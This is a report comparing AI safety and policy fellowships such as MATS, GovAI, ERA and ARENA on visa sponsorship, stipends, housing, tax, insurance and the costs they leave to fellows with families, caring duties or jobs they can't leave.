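By contrast, LawAI, which runs a winter fellowship on law and AI with an EU track, sponsors UK visas through a partner for a single week in Cambridge in February 2027. It pays the visa fee and health surcharge, and tries to arrange remote work for anyone who can't get a visa. A small program can evidently find a visa sponsor, at least in the UK.

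### Whether these rules waste expertise

US AI governance affects many people outside the United States, and some of them know things that American officials need to learn. GovAI lists China studies among the useful backgrounds for its Washington fellowship, but a scholar in Beijing or Taipei who has spent years on Chinese AI policy can't join it without US work authorization. Writing from Latin America in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026) stated that many influential positions require US citizenship and asked whether people there would have to migrate to make a big difference.

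Governments also lose expertise through their own hiring rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, reported that the EU citizenship requirement had slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the number of AI experts with European nationality was "very small". The AI Office had just over 125 staff at the time, while the UK AI Security Institute had about 250, including around 90 technical staff.

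Citizenship explains only part of that gap. The UK institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and could pay above normal civil service rates. The AI Office also took months to hire people, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The comparison suggests openness to foreigners helps but doesn't show how much.

In the United States, CAISI has advertised for AI security researchers under a special hiring power for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates". A fellowship can't change whom NIST is allowed to hire, so a shortage of citizens with the right skills strengthens the case for giving places to American engineers who could become government officials, rather than to foreigners the government can't employ. Organizers have good reason to consider this, since a GovAI cohort has about 20 places.

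The strength of this reply depends on where alumni end up. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, and names the State Department and the Department of War among their employers. But it counts government and other policy jobs together, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni needed to be citizens. The program also chose people who were already eligible for US jobs, so their success can't show how foreign fellows would have done.

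Talos's record is more mixed. Of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, 58 took jobs in AI policy and safety. Some joined the EU AI Office, which requires EU citizenship, but others went to the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD and think tanks such as RAND Europe. Talos doesn't give the number at each employer, but a fellow without an EU passport could have taken at least some of these jobs, which supports treating citizenship as a preference.

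The case for excluding people who need visas is therefore strong for placements in federal agencies, reasonable for Congress and weak for think tanks. Horizon already separates its applicants into those three tracks, so it could keep its current rule for the government tracks and sponsor a few J-1 visas for think tank placements. This would take staff time, and the fellows might still struggle to find a permanent job in Washington. But a Kenyan or Brazilian policy researcher could use what they learned in their own government, where their citizenship would be an advantage.

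## What the move costs a fellow

A fellow who gets the right visa still has to pay to move for a program that may last only nine or ten weeks. Programs cover different parts of the cost, so the biggest stipend isn't always the best offer.

### What each program covers

The table compares the latest terms each program has published. Some programs provide a room and others leave fellows to rent one, so the last column shows how much of the weekly payment remains after an average rent. According to the flatshare website SpareRoom (2026), the average room costs £1,002 a month in inner London and £792 in Cambridge, including bills. SpareRoom's *US Rental Index Q1 2026* (2026) gives an average of $1,353 for the San Francisco Bay Area. A pound was worth $1.3082 on November 21, according to Financial News' *UK rent inflation holds at 3.8% as London house prices fall 3.5%* (2026).

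| Program | Payment | Housing | Travel | Meals | Visa costs | Left per week after rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Berkeley | $19,200 for 12 weeks | Provided | Covered | Weekday lunch and dinner | J-1 covered | $1,600 |
| Astra, Berkeley | $8,400 a month for 5 months | Not listed | Not listed | Shared meals at the office | Support, fees not mentioned | $1,626 |
| LASR Labs, London | £15,000 for 13 weeks | Not listed | Flights covered | Food provided | Support, fees not mentioned | £923 ($1,207) |
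| GovAI, London | £12,000 for 12 weeks | Not listed | Support | Weekday lunch | Sponsorship, fees not mentioned | £769 ($1,006) |
| Pivotal, London | £6,000 for 9 weeks (£8,000 for senior fellows) | £2,000 towards rent | Covered | Weekday meals | Not listed | £658 ($860) |
| ERA, Cambridge | £10,000 for 10 weeks | Not provided | Covered | During working hours | Covered | £817 ($1,069) |
| ARENA, London | None, for 4 to 5 weeks | Provided | Covered | Provided | Covered | £0 |

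MATS and Astra leave a fellow almost equally well off, although Astra pays far more in cash. Constellation also gives Astra fellows $2,000 for workshops and conferences, but it lists no money for housing or flights. It covered both for the first cohort in early 2024, on top of a stipend, according to its announcement at the time. A fellow who wants to live alone does worse under the current terms. Rentometer's *Average Rent in Berkeley, CA* (2026) puts a studio at about $2,240 a month, which would leave an Astra fellow about $1,420 a week.

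MATS offered a stipend of $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026 and now offers $19,200. Larkin's guide still listed the old rate, $1,250 a week, in November 2026. The guide also says that fellows in London get a housing stipend instead of a room. MATS promises housing without distinguishing between the two cities, so fellows going to London should ask which they will get.

ERA has replaced free housing with cash. Its winter 2026 cohort received a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year and free accommodation, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). Ten weeks at that rate would come to about £6,560, so the current £10,000 includes roughly £3,440 in place of a room. An average Cambridge room costs about £1,830 for ten weeks, so most fellows should gain from the change if they can find a room at an ordinary price. In August 2026, ERA's home page still listed lodging among the costs it covers, but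 ERA tells fellows in its FAQ that it neither provides nor guarantees accommodation. ERA also says in the FAQ that it sponsors visas, which its other descriptions leave unclear.

Häberli and colleagues offer Pivotal's £2,000 only to people who don't already live in London. It covers nearly all of the £2,081 that nine weeks in an average inner London room would cost. Pivotal still pays the least per week of the programs that offer a stipend.

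### The same fellow in Berkeley and in London

Suppose a fellow from abroad has offers for January 2027 from MATS in Berkeley and GovAI in London, and needs a visa for either. Both programs last about twelve weeks. MATS provides a room, while GovAI pays a salary and the fellow has to find a room.

The example assumes that breakfast costs £4 in London and $5 in Berkeley, and that any other meal costs £10 in London and $13 in Berkeley. It counts only the meals that the program doesn't provide, and leaves out flights because MATS covers them and GovAI helps with them. The UK visa costs £340 before any health surcharge.

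SpareRoom's average comes from advertisements for ordinary flatshares. A furnished room booked from abroad for three months usually costs more, so the last column adds 50% to the rent, which is a guess. LASR, Pivotal and ARENA all use the LISA office in Shoreditch. Part of Shoreditch is in the EC postcode area, where the average room in an ordinary flatshare costs 29% more than the inner London average.

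| | MATS, Berkeley | GovAI, ordinary flatshare | GovAI, short let |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $19,200 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Rent | $0 | £2,775 | £4,162 |
| Food | $1,044 | £1,416 | £1,416 |
| Visa | $0 | £340 | £340 |
| Left before tax | $18,156 | £7,469 | £6,082 |
| Left in dollars | $18,156 | $9,771 | $7,956 |

The MATS stipend is worth about $3,500 more than GovAI's salary. After rent, food and visa fees, the gap grows to about $8,400, or $10,200 if the London fellow has to take a short let. Both fellows would still save money if they had no bills at home.

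LASR falls between the two. If the food it provides covers weekday lunches and dinners, a fellow in an average room would have about £10,800 left after thirteen weeks, or roughly $14,100.

The room is worth between $3,750 and $6,200 to the Berkeley fellow, depending on whether they would otherwise have shared a home or rented a studio. Rent data for small apartments are noisy. Rentometer gives a lower figure for one-bedrooms than for studios. By contrast, Berkeley Rent Board's *2025 Market Medians Report* (2026), which uses rents that landlords registered for new tenancies, gives monthly medians of $1,895 for studios and $2,280 for one-bedrooms. At that studio rent, twelve weeks would cost about $5,250.

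### Why a room and a cash stipend suit different people

A provided room helps most when a fellow arrives from abroad without savings or contacts. They don't have to judge neighborhoods from photographs, persuade a landlord to accept a tenant with no local credit history, or send a deposit to a stranger. ERA gives fellows guidance on renting in the UK, including budgets and websites, but they still have to search for housing themselves.

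Finding a room in London has become harder. SpareRoom counted 7.3% fewer rooms on offer in inner London in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 11.3% fewer in the EC area. The fall came after the Renters' Rights Act took effect in England in May. The act generally lets tenants leave with two months' notice, which suits a short program. But it also stops most landlords from taking more than a month's rent in advance, which foreign tenants without a UK guarantor often used to offer. Many of these rules don't apply to a room in the landlord's own home.

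Cash is better than free housing for anyone who already has somewhere to stay. A fellow who can live with a sister in London could keep nearly all of GovAI's £12,000, while a free room in Berkeley is worth little to someone who already rents there. Cash also lets people choose how to live. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows private rooms in shared housing, which it considers part of the community it provides. Shared housing probably helps people who move alone and know nobody, but it doesn't suit a couple with a baby.

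Programs that pay no stipend mainly suit people who already have an income. Constellation's Visiting Fellows can often keep a salary from an employer at home, but someone between jobs would find it hard to accept the same terms. ARENA doesn't pay participants either, but it covers nearly all their expenses for four or five weeks, so someone without an income mostly has to pay bills at home.

MATS fellows may get less help with housing if they continue into the extension phase. The $7,680 a month that MATS pays extension fellows appears to include the housing money, and it is only about $750 more than the main phase pays over a calendar month. The extra $750 covers a little over half the rent on an average Bay Area room, so an extension fellow in Berkeley could have less to spend after rent than during the first twelve weeks.

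### Money a fellow needs before the first payment

Even a generous stipend arrives after some of the moving costs are due. Deposits on most English tenancies can't exceed five weeks' rent, which is £1,156 for an average inner London room. A GovAI fellow might need about £2,500 for the deposit, the first month's rent and a £340 visa fee before the first salary payment, plus the price of a flight if GovAI reimburses it later. The fellow may also have to show savings for the visa.

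Programs often promise to "cover" travel without explaining whether they buy the ticket or repay the fellow. ARENA covers "expenses incurred in acquiring a travel visa", which sounds like reimbursement. Waiting for reimbursement is a minor inconvenience for someone with a credit card and a salary, but a recent graduate in Nairobi may have to borrow the money. Applicants can ask the program to book the flight directly, pay part of the stipend early or guarantee their first month's living costs for the UK visa.

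The move can also bring smaller burdens, such as renewing a passport. ERA requires fellows' passports to have a blank page and be valid until September 26, 2027, six months after the program ends. Someone whose passport expires in the summer would have to renew it before applying for a visa, and some governments take weeks to issue a new one.

The worst case is a refusal after the fellow has booked everything. They could lose the visa fee, a flight and a rental deposit, and may already have given notice to their employer and landlord. None of the seven programs explains in its call for applications who would pay for these losses. The risk can arise even without a visa application. In its 2024 guide, Pivotal Research advised fellows to be ready to show border officials proof of accommodation, such as a hotel booking or rental agreement, so some fellows would have committed to a room before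 they knew whether the UK would let them in.

A refundable hotel booking for the first week or two is safer than a three-month contract, though it costs more per night. Fellows can also wait for their visa before resigning or giving up a lease, if their notice periods allow it. Those with long notice periods may have to choose between risking their job and asking to start late.

### Rent at home, tax and insurance

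Most packages cover a fellow's housing during the program but not the home they leave behind. A fellow who keeps an apartment at $1,200 a month would spend about $3,320 on it over twelve weeks, which in the example would leave about $14,800 in Berkeley and $6,400 in London. Subletting would help, but some leases forbid it, and few people want a room for exactly those dates. Students who can move out of a dormitory may avoid this cost, while homeowners with mortgages may pay much more.

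Tax can reduce a fellow's income further. MATS tells fellows that they may owe tax on their grants in the countries where they are tax residents. The United States can also tax a visitor on money from a US source, and it generally requires the payer to withhold 14% of a taxable fellowship grant to a nonresident on a J-1. That would be $2,688 of the MATS stipend, leaving the Berkeley fellow in the example with about $15,500. A tax treaty may reduce the amount, and many countries give credit for tax paid abroad. Free housing can also count as taxable income.

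GovAI's £12,000 is just under the £12,570 that most people in the UK can earn each year before paying income tax. A fellow with no other UK income might therefore owe no income tax there, although payroll contributions could still apply. Americans have to report their income to the US government wherever they earn it, and three months abroad is normally too short to qualify for the main exclusion on foreign earnings. An American fellow in London could therefore owe income tax in the US even if they owe none in the UK. Fellows who stay for an extension may become tax residents of the host country, which can change what they owe.

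The programs rarely mention insurance, so it is easy to forget. J-1 visitors must have health coverage, but MATS doesn't list insurance among its benefits, so fellows should ask whether the J-1 costs it covers include a policy. Visitors to the UK may have to pay for hospital treatment, depending on their nationality. Someone who resigns from a US job to attend may also lose their employer's health insurance, including coverage for a partner or children who stay behind.

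Longer-established fellowships also leave fellows with costs to cover. The Loeb Fellowship, a year-long program at Harvard's design school, pays $57,500. According to its *Financial Matters*, fellows pay for their own health insurance and child care and owe tax on the stipend and their travel grants. But the program tries to house whole families, in apartments and shared buildings.

### Partners and children

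None of the seven packages in the first table lists anything for a partner or a child. UK and US exchange visas can allow fellows to bring family, but each person needs a flight, insurance and usually a visa.

A couple who turned down MATS's room and rented a one-bedroom apartment at the Rent Board's median would pay about $6,300 for twelve weeks, if they could find a landlord who would accept so short a lease. That would leave about $11,800 of the stipend before subtracting tax, a second flight, the partner's food and any lost earnings. Few parents would move a child to a new school for three months, and full-time child care in Berkeley or London could easily use up the rest.

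If a fellow who normally collects the children from school leaves the family at home, the other parent has to pay someone to collect them or work less. The fellow would also have to pay for a flight home halfway through, and might not be able to return if their visa allows only a single entry.

The money matters less when a program lets people stay for only part of the time. MATS's Residency allows part-time stays and helps with family relocation, but it takes people who already have a research record. Constellation lets Visiting Fellows arrive late or leave early if they attend most of the program. For its fellowship, MATS says many mentors are open to remote participation, especially for people with family obligations.

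Fellows' own accounts could show how often these costs decide whether someone moves. In the accounts that Constellation publishes for Astra, fellows praise the mentors, conversations and community and don't mention money. These fellows all managed to attend, however. MATS's 2024 extension provides a little more evidence, since some fellows worked remotely for personal reasons, but MATS didn't separate family reasons from financial ones.

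### Carers and people who can't get leave

A larger stipend wouldn't help everyone. Someone who looks after a disabled parent may be unable to leave for twelve weeks, particularly if the parent needs them every day. A cash stipend could pay for a professional carer, unlike a free room, but only if the parent would accept one. Remote work is the only realistic option for many carers, and the in-person programs allow little of it.

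Employers can be just as big an obstacle. ERA accepts people with jobs but requires them to take leave, and it offers letters they can show their employers. A letter might persuade a university or government department that sees a benefit in the fellowship, but it is less likely to persuade a small company that would have to cover three months of work, or a competitor of the fellow's future employer.

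People who can't get leave have to resign, so they lose their salary and have no guaranteed job to return to. Someone who earns $150,000 a year gives up about $34,600 over twelve weeks, considerably more than MATS's stipend and room are worth together. The risk is smaller for those who want to change careers anyway, because MATS says about three quarters of its fellows continue into an extension. The risk is still large for someone whose family depends on one income, or whose visa in their current country depends on their job. For example, an Indian engineer who resigns from a sponsored job in Germany to attend could lose the right to return there.

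ARENA is the easiest of the seven to attend without resigning. Participants who already know the basics of deep learning can ask to skip the first week if they couldn't attend otherwise, which leaves four weeks, or 20 working days. A full-time British employee on the legal minimum of 28 days' holiday, including eight public holidays, could just manage this by using the whole year's allowance, if their employer let them take it all at once. They would still be paid, so the lack of a stipend would matter much less.

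The longer programs mostly reserve flexibility for people who are already strong candidates. GovAI recognizes that its terms may be an obstacle for senior professionals and academics, and can sometimes adjust them for "candidates with exceptional profiles". MATS's part-time option works much the same way. These exceptions make sense for programs with few places, but a 24-year-old with an ailing parent and no publications has the same difficulty as a professor and much less chance of an exception.
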